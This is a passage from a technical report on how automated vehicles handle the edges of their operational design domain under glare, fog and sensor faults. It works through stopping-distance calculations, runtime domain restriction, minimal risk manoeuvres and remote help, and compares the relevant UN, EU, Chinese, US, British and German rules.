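If the warning comes before departure, the operator can choose another route, delay the trip, or send a vehicle with a more suitable ODD. During the trip, the car can still detour, switch to a slower mode, or warn the driver several times that a takeover is coming. When only a few seconds remain, a Level 3 system can ask the driver to intervene, and a Level 4 system has to stop.

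The same condition can be planned for one car and unplanned for another. The CEDR report lists a bright, low sun among the conditions without a fixed location, but a car with a map and a clock can calculate that the road will turn towards the sun in two kilometres. Fog becomes a planned exit if a roadside weather station reports it in time, but a splash of mud on the lens remains unplanned. Vreeswijk and colleagues say the station's reports have to arrive more often than visibility changes significantly, which they put at about once a minute.

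They also recommend a time allowance for conditions that can cause unplanned exits, so that a momentary violation doesn't trigger a sudden stop. But a car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) that waits three seconds for glare to pass travels 90 metres with a reduced view.

### The time budget for sudden glare

Suppose this car comes round a bend into a low sun, and its camera's detection range falls to 60 metres. The monitor needs one second to detect the problem, and the driver is assumed to need five more to take over. In that time the car travels

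30 × (1 + 5) = 180 metres

If the car brakes at 5 m/s² instead, after the same one-second delay, it needs

30 × 1 + 30² / (2 × 5) = 120 metres

If a stationary obstacle is 60 metres ahead when the glare begins, the car reaches it long before the driver has control. If the car brakes instead, it still hits the obstacle at about 24 m/s (88 km/h). To stop in time, it would have to brake at 15 m/s², about one and a half times the acceleration of gravity, which ordinary tyres can't achieve even on a dry road.

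Braking at 5 m/s² also exceeds the CEDR report's recommended limit for a stop of this kind, which is 0.4 g, or 3.9 m/s², to protect the traffic behind. At 3.9 m/s², the car needs about 145 metres to stop.

If the camera had a clear view of 150 metres just before the glare began, the car can brake to a halt on road that it has already found empty. This protects against stationary obstacles but not against a pedestrian who steps out in the meantime. It also doesn't help where the road ahead comes into view just as the glare begins, as at a crest, a tunnel exit or the bend in the example.

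The five-second takeover is an assumption, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. After the monitor's one-second delay, only 30 of the 60 metres remain, and the car covers them in another second. Even someone who looked up from reading, understood the scene and took the wheel within that second would have no room left to brake. Including the monitor's delay, a five-second takeover followed by braking at 5 m/s² requires 270 metres, and a ten-second takeover requires 420.

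A design has to allow for slow drivers, because many people would not be ready if the system gave them only the average takeover time. Glare makes taking over harder, because the sun that blinds the camera also shines into the eyes of a driver who has just looked up from a screen. Regulations set minimum warning times, but a longer warning helps only if the system can drive safely until it ends.

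The car can avoid the problem by slowing down before it reaches the glare. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), it can stop within 60 metres. Slowing from 30 to 20 m/s at a gentle 2 m/s² takes five seconds and 125 metres, so the car has to start slowing at least 125 metres before the glare. If it predicts the glare a kilometre ahead, it has 33 seconds at 30 m/s before reaching it, which gives a driver much more time to take over.

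A second kind of sensor can also close the gap, if it can detect a stationary obstacle at 120 metres without the camera's help. Radar works in low sun, but it can still miss a stationary obstacle. In the Virginia Tech tests, one clean radar never tracked a parked car during the faster slalom. The perception software must also give the saturated images less weight, and the fusion networks tested with camera fog failed to do this with fogged ones.

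### Restricting the ODD while driving

Ian Colwell and colleagues at the University of Waterloo proposed a systematic way to slow down or otherwise limit a car in 2018. Their restricted operational domain is the part of the ODD in which the car can still operate with its present capabilities. According to Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, the supervising software works in four steps:

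1. Health monitors report the condition of the car's subsystems.
2. A manager uses the reports to work out the current restrictions on the ODD.
3. A monitor checks whether the car is operating within them.
4. A supervisor selects an operating mode, which can be an emergency manoeuvre.

The simulated motorway car from the discussion of ODD limits shows how this could work. If its lidar fails at night, the health monitor reports the loss. The manager looks up the camera's range, 135 metres, and lowers the permitted speed from 130 to 115 km/h. The monitor finds that the car is driving too fast for the restricted domain, and the supervisor slows it at 2 m/s², which takes about two seconds. In daylight, the camera alone reaches 205 metres, so the car would not need to slow down after the same failure.

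A system that could only drive normally or stop would have stopped in both cases. The restriction translates a technical report ("lidar unavailable") into a speed limit and keeps the car moving where its remaining sensors are adequate.

In the thesis *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, Colwell describes a working implementation on the university's research vehicle and calls it a proof of concept. Nolte and colleagues note that the 2018 paper left to future work the important question of how the driving software should use the monitoring results. They argue that a car needs to adapt its driving decisions to its remaining capabilities, and that it may also need a separate fallback for critical errors because these decisions can take seconds.

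Colwell and colleagues designed the method for system failures. Glare is harder to handle because the health monitor has to assess the image as well as the hardware. The manager then needs an estimate of how far away the network can detect a pedestrian in that glare. If that estimate is too high, the car will keep going too fast, and every step will appear to be working correctly.

*Adaptive Operational Design Domain*, by Mut, Sauter and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, proposes a similar idea. In its example, a car with weakened brakes continues at a lower maximum speed or with larger gaps to other traffic. If the software can't find a suitable set of limits quickly enough, the car may still have to stop. The paper doesn't test the proposal.

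### Dividing the ODD into small parts

In 2019, Philip Koopman and colleagues proposed the micro-ODDs mentioned earlier, each with its own driving behaviour. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) gives two of their examples, a long drive at 50 km/h on a dry road and a drive on ice, where the car goes more slowly and carefully. The maker defines micro-ODDs in advance by outside conditions, whereas Colwell's restriction depends on what the car can still do. A car can use both, for instance by looking up the limits for a wet road and then lowering them further because a sensor is dirty.

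Conditions can change faster than a car can adapt. Fraunhofer gives the example of one car following another on a motorway when rain starts. A gap that was safe on the dry road can then become too short, even though neither car has made an error.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s, and the following car needs one second to react. On a dry road it can count on braking at 5 m/s², while the car ahead might brake at 8 m/s². The required gap is the difference between their stopping distances, about 48 metres. If rain reduces these braking rates to 3 and 5 m/s², the required gap grows to about 67 metres. If the following car slows by 2 m/s, the required gap falls to about 49 metres. At a gentle 1 m/s² this takes two seconds, during which the actual gap grows from 48 to about 50 metres, so the car is safe again.

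If the car ahead brakes hard at the start of those two seconds, the following car has to brake at about 3.6 m/s² to avoid a collision, which is harder than it can reliably brake. Fraunhofer therefore sets thresholds for the available braking and the time needed to become safe again. These thresholds determine whether the car can continue driving or has to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a minimal risk condition.

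### How the response affects the hardware

A car that must keep driving after losing a sensor needs more backup than one that only has to stop. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) explores this with a computer model of a Level 4 car that has eight sensors and duplicated computers, networks and power supplies. The model scores how much each sensor contributes to each of the car's abilities in conditions such as rain and fog. In fog, radar scores 0.90 for measuring relative speed, while lidar scores 0.33 and a camera 0.18.

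After a fault, the car must retain a set share of its original performance. For perception, the share is 70% if the car has to keep driving and 50% if it only has to stop. The model checks the car as a whole, then the front, rear, left and right separately.

The original design passed every check of the whole car but failed six of the directional checks. The largest shortfall was in measuring the relative speed of objects ahead after the radars failed in urban fog. Checking only whether the car could still measure relative speed would not have revealed this.

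The researchers then varied how the car responds to five sensor problems: camera failure, lidar failure, radar failure, misalignment and dirt. The car could either drive on or stop for each problem, which gives 32 combinations. With the same hardware, the design became acceptable in four of them, and in all four the car stops if its cameras, lidars or radars fail.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that stopping requires less perception. Ferreira and Fallahi make clear that they invented all the scores and thresholds for the demonstration. In fog without radar, a stopping car still has to judge how quickly the vehicle ahead is slowing, so a maker would need evidence before accepting the 50% threshold. The cost calculation also leaves out towing and interrupted trips, so it understates the cost of frequent stopping.

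### Remote help

In remote assistance, a remote operator gives the ADS advice, such as a route around an obstacle, and the ADS continues to drive. In remote driving, the operator steers and brakes in real time. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) proposes combining the ODDs of an ADS and a remote driving system so that the vehicle can operate in more places and conditions than with either alone.

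Brettin and colleagues identify a problem with using remote help this way. In their example, an automated car reaches a construction site outside its ODD and calls an operator, who guides it through. If the connection fails halfway, the ADS would have to stop the car safely by itself, in surroundings it wasn't designed to handle and had called for help to get through. They describe this as close to a paradox.

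Better mobile coverage reduces the problem but can't eliminate it, because the carmaker doesn't control the network. Brettin and colleagues therefore propose that remote operation should be possible only where the vehicle can still carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself. The car's ability to stop, rather than the quality of the connection, then sets the boundary of the remote operator's ODD.

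In one example, both the ADS and the remote system can handle an 80 km/h highway in dry weather. The ADS can't drive in rain, but the vehicle can still stop itself safely, so a remote operator may continue the drive. Neither system can handle snow, so an authority could permit the vehicle to operate on that highway in summer but not in winter.

The paper makes a conceptual argument without an experiment, and one of its four authors works for Vay, a company that operates remotely driven cars. The argument is sound, but it moves much of the difficulty into the stopping system, which has to recognise lanes, vehicles and people in rain that the ADS can't drive in. The researchers acknowledge that this would be a Level 4 system, since no driver is there to take over, and that it would be hard to build. The stopping system's task is still easier than the ADS's, because it only has to bring the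 car to a safe stop.

Remote help is much less useful for sensor limits than for confusing road layouts. An operator may understand a construction site that the software can't interpret, but in glare the operator sees the same saturated camera image and can't spot a pedestrian who is missing from it. Even with a good image, a quarter-second delay means that a car travelling at 20 m/s is 5 metres ahead of where the operator sees it.

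### Stopping on the remaining sensors

The same paradox can arise without a remote operator. If the car detects the ODD boundary early enough, it can start and finish its stop inside the ODD. But if glare comes on suddenly, or the monitor misses the exit from the ODD, the car has to stop in conditions its maker may never have tested.

The CEDR report sets out an order of preference for the manoeuvre, taken from the ISO 23793 standard, which was then still in development:

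1. Stop on the shoulder or in a roadside parking place.
2. Move to the slowest lane within reach, nearest the shoulder, and stop there.
3. Stop in the current lane.
4. Brake in a straight line, if the car can no longer keep to its lane.

The better options require the car to perceive more. To reach the shoulder from the middle lane, it has to detect traffic beside and behind it and confirm that nothing is parked on the shoulder. It may still be able to do this with low sun ahead, because the rear and side cameras point away from the sun. Dense fog affects the cameras and lidars in every direction, so the car could be left with the last two options when other drivers are least able to see it.

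Makers can add a separate, simpler system to stop the vehicle. Czarnecki's *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* shows a design with a full driving system in one channel, a minimal fallback in another, and a monitor for each. This protects against a computer failure, but if both channels use the same forward camera, glare disables both. Brettin and colleagues also want a dedicated stopping system, whereas the first part of ISO 23793, published in 2024, treats the manoeuvre as a function of the ADS. When the problem is a sensor limit, that choice matters less than whether the stopping function has a source of information unaffected by the glare or fog.

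According to the CEDR report, road authorities most fear a car that stops in a live lane. If the lane carries 1,200 vehicles an hour and the car stands there for 15 minutes, about 300 vehicles have to avoid it. Drivers heading into the same low sun may notice it late, and its hazard lights can be hard to see against the glare. A driver travelling at 30 m/s who first sees it at 60 metres hits it at about 88 km/h, by the same calculation as for the automated car.

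Vreeswijk and colleagues consider even the straight stop less risky than continuing at full speed without reliable steering. Brettin and colleagues are more critical, concluding from an earlier simulation that such a stop can be unsafe under their assumptions. They simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection and braked in a straight line on an urban road, with another vehicle behind. They varied the braking and the following driver's reaction time, and found a high probability of a rear-end collision even when the car braked no harder than a person would.

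The two positions are compatible, since a stop can be dangerous and still be better than driving on blind at full speed. But a car that has lost only part of its detection range can slow down and look for a safer place to stop. With 60 metres of reliable range, it can continue at up to 72 km/h, and at that speed it would reach an exit two kilometres away in 100 seconds. It would be slower than the surrounding traffic, which is also a risk, and the maker has to design and test this mode in advance. A restricted operational domain could include this mode, so that the car has to stop in its lane only when the remaining range is too short for any useful speed.

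Identical cars share the same limits, so many of them can stop at the same place and time, for example when a fleet turns into the sun at the same bend on a clear evening. The CEDR report considers such simultaneous stops highly improbable because each system has different limits, but that reasoning assumes a mix of models. TransAID, an earlier European project, proposed a service for cases like this, in which the road operator spreads takeovers over time and distance.

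## Meeting the rules for automated vehicles near and beyond the boundary

Makers can't choose freely between slowing down, handing over to the driver and stopping, because vehicle regulations prescribe some of these responses. National law determines who pays when a response fails. To understand how each rule treats sensor limits, it helps to ask who defines the ODD, whether the system must recognise the ODD's edge, what the system must do past that edge, and who is responsible for a crash there.

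Most of the rules come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which works under two treaties. Countries in the 1958 Agreement, such as the EU members, the UK and Japan, apply UN Regulations, under which an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The 1998 Agreement, which includes the United States and China, produces Global Technical Regulations, which don't bind manufacturers until a country puts them into national law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each party to the 1998 Agreement should start a process to adopt part or all of such a regulation, or tell the World Forum in writing why it can't.

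### UN Regulation 157 on lane keeping

UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that drive a car in its lane on a motorway. It limits the ODD to roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic, and to speeds of up to 130 km/h. The manufacturer declares the ODD within those limits.

The manufacturer also declares how far ahead the sensors detect, and the regulation sets a minimum that rises with the system's top speed, from 46 metres at 60 km/h to 150 metres at 130 km/h. These distances assume good grip. On a wet road that allows braking at only 3 m/s², a vehicle with a reaction time of one second can stop within 150 metres only if it is travelling at about 98 km/h or less.

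A second provision requires the system to have strategies for detecting conditions that shorten its detection range and compensating for them, for example by preventing activation, slowing down or returning control to the driver. The maker describes these strategies and the approval authority assesses them. The regulation sets no minimum visibility in metres and no angle for the sun, so two makers could win approval with quite different responses to the same fog.

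The maker must also provide evidence that wear and ageing won't reduce the sensors' performance below the minimum during the vehicle's life. This could be difficult, because the average light vehicle in the United States is already older than the ten-year life specified for some radars.

At the edge of the ODD, the system issues a transition demand, a signal for the driver to take over. For an event it can foresee, such as the end of the motorway, it must issue the demand early enough to stop the car before the event if the driver doesn't respond. For an unforeseen event, it issues the demand when it detects the event. If the driver doesn't respond, the system stops the car, but it normally has to wait at least ten seconds first.

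Those ten seconds are a problem in sudden glare, because at 108 km/h, waiting ten seconds and then braking takes more than 400 metres, as calculated earlier. The regulation normally limits braking in this manoeuvre to 4 m/s², but it lets the system slow down while it waits, which protects people in this case better than the demand does. The regulation also lets the system begin stopping at once after a severe failure, but it is doubtful that this exception applies, because a working camera facing the sun hasn't failed in ISO's sense.

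The regulation doesn't specify who pays for a crash. In September 2026, the UN working party on automated vehicles (GRVA) adopted amendments to it on safety management and on switching the system on in more than one territory, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises regulatory documents.

### UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance

Level 2 systems have their own regulation, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since September 2024. Instead of an ODD, it uses the term "system boundaries", defined as "verifiable or measurable limits or conditions established by a manufacturer". The manufacturer therefore sets the boundaries but can't define them only with words such as "heavy fog". The definition also covers conditions that affect the system's ability to work as intended, so low sun appears to count as a boundary whether or not the manufacturer lists it.

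The system doesn't have to recognise every boundary. UNECE accepts in the regulation's introduction that the system "may not be capable of recognizing certain environmental conditions", and expects the driver to stay in control. The regulation defines the operating modes by the system's own assessment. A feature is active when it "considers itself to be within its system boundaries" and provides assistance, and inactive when it considers itself outside them. A feature that hasn't detected that its camera is saturated can therefore still count as active.

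Once the system has detected a boundary, the regulation governs its behaviour, but the requirements are worded with different strength. The system "shall" meet some of them in every relevant test, but only "shall aim to" meet others, because circumstances or outside disturbances may prevent it. An authority would find it hard to fail a system for a single lapse in low sun under a "shall aim to" requirement.

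Detection range is defined more strictly, as the distance at which the system can "reliably recognise an object" after allowing for how the sensors deteriorate over the vehicle's life. A maker can't declare the range of a new camera behind clean glass if the lens will cloud with age.

Past the boundary, the driver has to take over the driving. UNECE states that "only a driver is in charge and responsible" for controlling the vehicle. The system has to check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, that their eyes are on the road, or both. It must warn an inattentive driver, and stop the car if the driver doesn't react. UNECE recognises that drivers supervise less as they come to trust a better system, and that current monitors can't directly detect a driver who looks at the road but is thinking about something else.

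Under the reporting rules, a crash counts as safety-critical if the system was in "on" mode and either someone needed medical help or an airbag deployed. "On" includes stand-by, so a crash can't be excluded on the grounds that glare made the feature inactive a second before the impact.

### The EU regulation on driverless vehicles

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers driverless vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes between two points, and in automated valet parking. The manufacturer describes the ODD in its application for type approval. Member states can still regulate where and how the vehicles operate in traffic, so type approval doesn't by itself allow a vehicle on every road that fits its ODD.

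EU law treats sensor limits as a safety problem even when the system has no fault. Its examples of critical scenarios include "low sunlight glaring cameras", and it defines operational safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards such as missed detections, fog, rain, shadows and sunlight. This definition covers a failure to detect the pedestrian in the saturated patch.

Under the technical requirements in Annex II, the system must detect when its ODD conditions are no longer met and anticipate exits from the ODD. The conditions it must recognise include rain, snow, fog, light intensity, time of day and lane markings. Of these rules, this is the most specific requirement to recognise conditions that degrade sensors, although the manufacturer sets the limits for each condition.

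When the vehicle reaches the boundary, it must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. It can't hand over to a person while moving, because a vehicle with both manual and automated modes may switch between them only at a standstill. A remote operator may help but is not allowed to drive. The vehicle must therefore rely on its remaining sensors until it has stopped.

After the stop, a person on board or a remote operator may ask the system to move the vehicle to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h. With a reaction time of one second and braking of 5 m/s², a vehicle at that speed stops within two metres. Even a badly degraded sensor may be good enough to move the vehicle out of a live lane at this speed.

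*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment that took effect in March 2026, adds requirements for valet parking, including a maximum speed of 30 km/h. Until now, makers could register only 1,500 driverless vehicles of one type in the EU each year, and the amendment is a step toward lifting that limit for parking features.

A short part of the amendment covers the edge of the ODD. The vehicle must go straight to a minimal risk condition when it recognises misuse or damage. If it only appears to have left the ODD, for instance because of a brief positioning error, it may continue once it confirms that it is still inside. This avoids needless stops, but if the positioning error persists, the vehicle could wrongly confirm that it is inside.

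The manufacturer is "the sole responsible" for meeting these parking requirements, even if another company runs the car park. This means the manufacturer answers to the approval authority, but it doesn't determine who compensates an injured person.

### Global Technical Regulation 26 and UN Regulation 185

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum adopted rules for automated driving systems of every kind, from motorway features to urban robotaxis. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under the 1998 Agreement and UN Regulation 185 under the 1958 Agreement. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft relied on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to sell, instead of a single performance threshold. According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum that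 the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver and must pose no unreasonable risk. Makers have to support this with simulation, track tests and road trials. An assessor can use the comparison with a human driver in fog, even without a limit in metres. A careful driver who could see only 60 metres would slow to about 70 km/h, so a maker whose system drives faster would have to explain why.

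The maker defines the ODD here too. AAMVA (2026), commenting on behalf of US motor vehicle administrators, describes a duty in the draft to state the geographic area, road types, weather, light and traffic in which the maker has validated safe operation. Consumer Reports (2026) notes that the draft also covers safe management of ODD boundaries, including the transition to a minimal risk condition, which the adopted texts call a mitigated risk condition.

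Neither regulation is in general force yet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* expected entry into force in about a month, but the legal notice for Regulation 185 gives the parties six months from 30 July 2026 to object (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of them do so, the regulation enters into force when that period ends, around the end of January 2027. The entry into force of Global Technical Regulation 26 depends on each country's own procedure.

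### What the new UN rules leave open at the boundary

Experts are working on a second phase, with proposals due by January 2029, and several of their papers concern the edge of the ODD. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a transport safety group want to change what happens when too little time remains for a handover. According to GlobalAutoRegs, their proposal would require one class of features with a fallback user to go to a mitigated risk condition in that case, so that an unprepared person doesn't have to take control. Sudden glare is one such case. The proposal suggests that its sponsors find the adopted wording unclear.

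A British paper from the same list raises questions about the mitigated risk condition, including what a feature may do after reaching one. It also gives three ways to record what happens after an ODD exit. The choice matters to anyone who must later establish whether the system or a person was driving.

The rules also leave a gap about where a car stops. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on the reporting annex, argues that makers don't have to report a vehicle that reaches its mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place, because the regulation doesn't define an unsafe stopping place. A car that stops in a live lane just beyond a bend, with low sun in following drivers' eyes, would then count as a success under this heading. The experts postponed until the next phase the question of stops whose location may have contributed to a collision.

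### The dispute over the UN guidance document

A separate guidance document is meant to explain how authorities and manufacturers should interpret the two new regulations. It adds no obligations, according to GlobalAutoRegs, but an authority deciding whether a car drove outside its ODD will probably consult it first. Two passages on the ODD caused disagreement.

UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a compromise on the wording of a passage that lists situations that count as operation outside the ODD. The passage now refers to "an ADS feature" instead of "the ADS", which suits a car with several features, since fog may put its motorway feature outside its ODD while a low-speed feature is still inside. The compromise also replaces "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions", which describes fog better because conditions can fail without anyone breaking a rule.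 An added "or" makes the listed situations alternatives, so any one of them seems to be enough to count as operation outside the ODD.

The other passage covers new areas of operation. Drafters had left it in square brackets, which mark text they haven't agreed on. A revised proposal of August 2026, summarised in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would remove the brackets. Under the passage, a maker that enters a new area within its ODD might not have to change the ODD, provided it has considered the conditions there. If the area has traffic laws or driving behaviour that the system hasn't been shown to handle, the maker must amend its safety case.

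For sensors, the outcome depends on how seriously makers take the proviso about conditions. Suppose a maker has validated a daylight service in Munich, at 48° north, and extends it to Helsinki, at 60° north. An ODD of "clear weather, daylight" covers both cities. But in late December the noon sun reaches nearly 19° above the horizon in Munich and less than 7° in Helsinki, so on a clear winter day in Helsinki a car can face low sun at any hour of daylight. The cameras would work near their limit far more often, even though the ODD hasn't changed. An authority could reasonably expect new evidence on glare before accepting the extension.

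The guidance is still a draft, so neither passage is final. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) reports that in May some countries wanted to finish it early, while others feared that changing the timetable would disrupt their national procedures. In July the experts settled nearly 60 requests for changes. GRVA reviewed the result in September and sent it to the World Forum for discussion in November 2026 and possible adoption in March 2027. The version listed for the November session is dated 13 November.

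### China's GB 44721:2026

China published a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and all types from July 2028. China's representative had told GRVA in January that the national rules would build on the draft Global Technical Regulation and add more detailed provisions.

The GlobalAutoRegs summary mainly details how the vehicle must stop. If the user of a Level 3 system doesn't take over, the system must carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre and be able to change lanes while doing so. It should aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic, but may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The car must turn on its hazard lights, let the user intervene, and block reactivation of the system until someone has restarted the powertrain. Similar requirements apply to Level 4 systems, which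 stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in the current lane, depending on how severe the failure is.

A maker can't meet the duty to change lanes with a forward camera and radar alone, because the car has to find a gap in traffic beside and behind it. Dense fog can make a lane change unsafe even when nothing has failed, but the summary mentions only severe failure as a reason for stopping in the lane. What a car may do in such fog will depend on how Chinese authorities treat a sensor limit without a fault.

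Having to restart the powertrain also makes a false alarm more disruptive. If a car stops for three seconds of glare, it can't simply resume its journey, so the maker has a strong reason to design it to slow down first and stop only when it must.

### The United States

US law doesn't require anyone to approve an ODD before a vehicle is sold. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and none of those standards sets limits for an ODD. NHTSA can act later if a vehicle poses an unreasonable risk to safety. Consumer Reports says the agency mostly judges that risk through its powers over defects and non-compliance. The first official examination of a boundary may therefore follow a series of crashes, as in the investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings.

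NHTSA has one way to set conditions in advance. A vehicle that doesn't meet every standard, perhaps because it has no steering wheel, needs an exemption before the maker can sell it. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes a new procedure in which the agency attaches an operational authorisation to the exemption and revises that authorisation as the system develops. A service might begin at low speed in a small area and expand later. For these vehicles, the authorisation can work much like an approved ODD. An otherwise identical vehicle that has a steering wheel and meets every standard needs no such authorisation, even though its sensors have the same limits.

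NHTSA collects crash information through a standing order that requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated systems and some driver assistance systems. The agency has also begun work on performance requirements for automated driving systems.

In July 2026, NHTSA opened a docket for new voluntary guidance, with comments due by 31 July 2027. NHTSA's summary for the UN experts, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, names 15 possible chapters, including the safety case, system capabilities, remote assistance and work zones. None has the ODD as its title, though several could cover it. AAMVA wants binding rules instead. It asked NHTSA to ensure that vehicles operate only within their validated ODD, and to require independent reviews and public summaries of safety cases.

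State law mostly decides who pays for a crash. A discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act* (2026) would treat the automated driving system as the driver, but that text is in brackets, which means it is still undecided.

### Liability in Britain and Germany

Most of the technical rules leave compensation to national law. Britain and Germany both let a victim claim without first proving what went wrong in the software, but they treat the person in the driver's seat differently.

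In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, which may be the maker. Under the Act, a vehicle is driving itself when nobody is controlling it and nobody needs to monitor it. If a car fails to detect the edge of its ODD, keeps driving in thick fog and hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian would therefore still seem to have a claim against the insurer, and the insurer and maker would argue about the boundary later.

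The person in charge has less protection, because the insurer owes them nothing if the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting the car start driving itself when this wasn't appropriate. Someone who switches the system on in fog that the manual excludes could lose a claim for their own injuries. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the user from prosecution for the way an authorised system drives, but that protection ends if the user ignores a transition demand until the time for taking over has run out. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the new UN rules to help bring automated vehicles to British roads.

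German law makes the keeper of a vehicle, usually its owner, liable for injuries it causes, regardless of fault, except in cases of force majeure. The driver is also liable unless they can show they weren't at fault. While a Level 3 system drives, the driver may look away from the road but must be ready to take over. They must take over at once when the system signals them to, or when obvious circumstances show that the conditions for using it no longer exist.

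The second duty makes the driver partly responsible for recognising the edge of the ODD. Thick fog is probably obvious even to a driver who is reading. Glare that saturates a camera but only makes a passenger squint is much less obvious, and mud on a sensor behind the grille isn't obvious at all. A driver could expect to be blamed for missing the fog and excused for missing the mud, while the glare would be open to argument.

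Germany also requires a state authority to approve the area in which a driverless vehicle operates, so the maker's ODD isn't the only boundary. The EU regulation leaves member states free to require this.

### Fixed limits and safety cases

A fixed limit rules out a weak design regardless of the maker's arguments. The simulated car whose camera reaches 135 metres at night can't qualify for 130 km/h under Regulation 157, which requires 150 metres at that speed. Under a safety-case rule, the maker could argue that stationary obstacles are rare on motorways and that other measures reduce the risk. The argument might be correct, but an assessor would have to judge it, and assessors might disagree.

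Fixed limits cover only the hazards their drafters thought of and could put in numbers. A car can pass a range test with a clean windscreen and still miss a pedestrian through a greasy one. A good safety case starts from the particular design, so it can cover the grease, the loss of contrast that leaves no pixel saturated, and a fusion network that gives its lidar too much weight. If a weak safety case leaves these hazards out, its argument still looks complete to the assessor.

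The checks on safety cases still need work. A British paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs found requirements in Regulation 185 with no matching provisions for assessing them, as well as assessment provisions with no matching requirements. Systems that use one network for the whole driving task are harder to check. Japan wants the experts to consider them separately, because such a network gives an investigator little insight into why the car acted as it did.

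Monitoring in service is meant to catch what a safety case overlooks. Makers can look for warning signs, such as short following distances, before crashes occur. In a European Commission analysis of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a US driving study, distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These indicators work only for objects that are measured, so if a car calculates time to collision from its own perception and misses a pedestrian, its data will not show the near miss. An outside source, such as a roadside camera or a complaint, would have to reveal it.

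Regulation 157 and the EU regulation combine fixed requirements with arguments from the maker, which seems wiser for sensor limits than relying on either alone. A minimum detection range is easy to state and check, but glare, dirt and their combinations are too varied for a table of limits, so the maker has to present an argument about them.

### Can a maker draw a convenient boundary?

Under all of these rules that address who defines the ODD, the maker defines most of it. The maker also knows best where its system fails, so it can exclude those conditions and report excellent results for the rest. The EU definition of unreasonable risk makes this easier because it compares the system with a manually driven vehicle only within the ODD.

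The EU parking rules contain a clearer example. Many of the tests place the "smallest relevant object" in the car's path. The regulation defines this as the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking feature can detect and respond to, and the manufacturer specifies it. If a feature detects a standing child but not a crawling one, the standing child becomes the test object and the feature can pass.

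The regulation has safeguards against this. It separately requires the feature to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path. The authority also sets the pass criteria and can ask for more scenarios, but it can ask for one with the crawling child only if it thinks of that case.

Where the rules require a system to recognise its boundary, makers can fairly argue that they remain responsible in low sun even if they exclude it. Instead of having to detect a pedestrian against the glare, the system must detect the glare and respond. This is often easier because the sun's position is predictable, and a car that slows down or stops before the glare is less likely to hit the pedestrian. If the system is still driving at full speed in conditions that the maker excluded, the exclusion is evidence against the maker. Narrow boundaries also reduce sales, as Mercedes-Benz and BMW discovered.

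This reply is much weaker at Level 2. A maker can exclude direct sun in the manual while the feature keeps steering into it, because Regulation 171 doesn't require the system to recognise every condition and the driver remains responsible. The exclusion then requires little of the maker, and the driver may never have read the warning. The reply is also weak for conditions that no monitor can detect reliably, such as a thin film on the glass.

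Regulators can limit a maker's freedom to define the ODD without writing all of it themselves. The EU lists conditions that a system must recognise, so a maker can't simply leave out fog or light. A measurable threshold for each condition lets an outsider check whether the car was inside its ODD, and a fixed minimum range stops the maker from choosing a speed that its sensors can't support.

### The four questions compared

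| Rule | Who defines the boundary | Must the system recognise the edge? | What it must do past the edge | Who answers for a crash there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 (Level 3 lane keeping) | Maker, within fixed limits on road type, speed and detection range | Yes, including conditions that reduce detection range | Ask the driver to take over, and stop if the driver doesn't | National law decides |
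| UN Regulation 171 (Level 2) | Maker, as measurable "system boundaries" | Not every condition | Respond to a boundary it detects, while the driver controls the car | Driver remains responsible for control |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, as amended in March 2026 (driverless) | Maker, while member states regulate use on the road | Yes, including fog, rain and light | Carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre without a handover on the move | National law decides; for valet parking, the maker alone answers for compliance |
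| Global Technical Regulation 26 and UN Regulation 185 (not yet in general force) | Maker, with evidence in a safety case | It must manage the boundary safely, according to comments on the draft | Hand over where the feature has a fallback user, or reach a mitigated risk condition | National law decides |
| China's GB 44721:2026 (new types from July 2027) | Not covered in the summary | Not covered in the summary | Stop at the roadside if possible, with lane changes where needed | Not covered in the summary |
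| US federal law | Maker, with NHTSA conditions for exempted vehicles | No general rule | No general rule | Mostly state law; NHTSA can act on defects |

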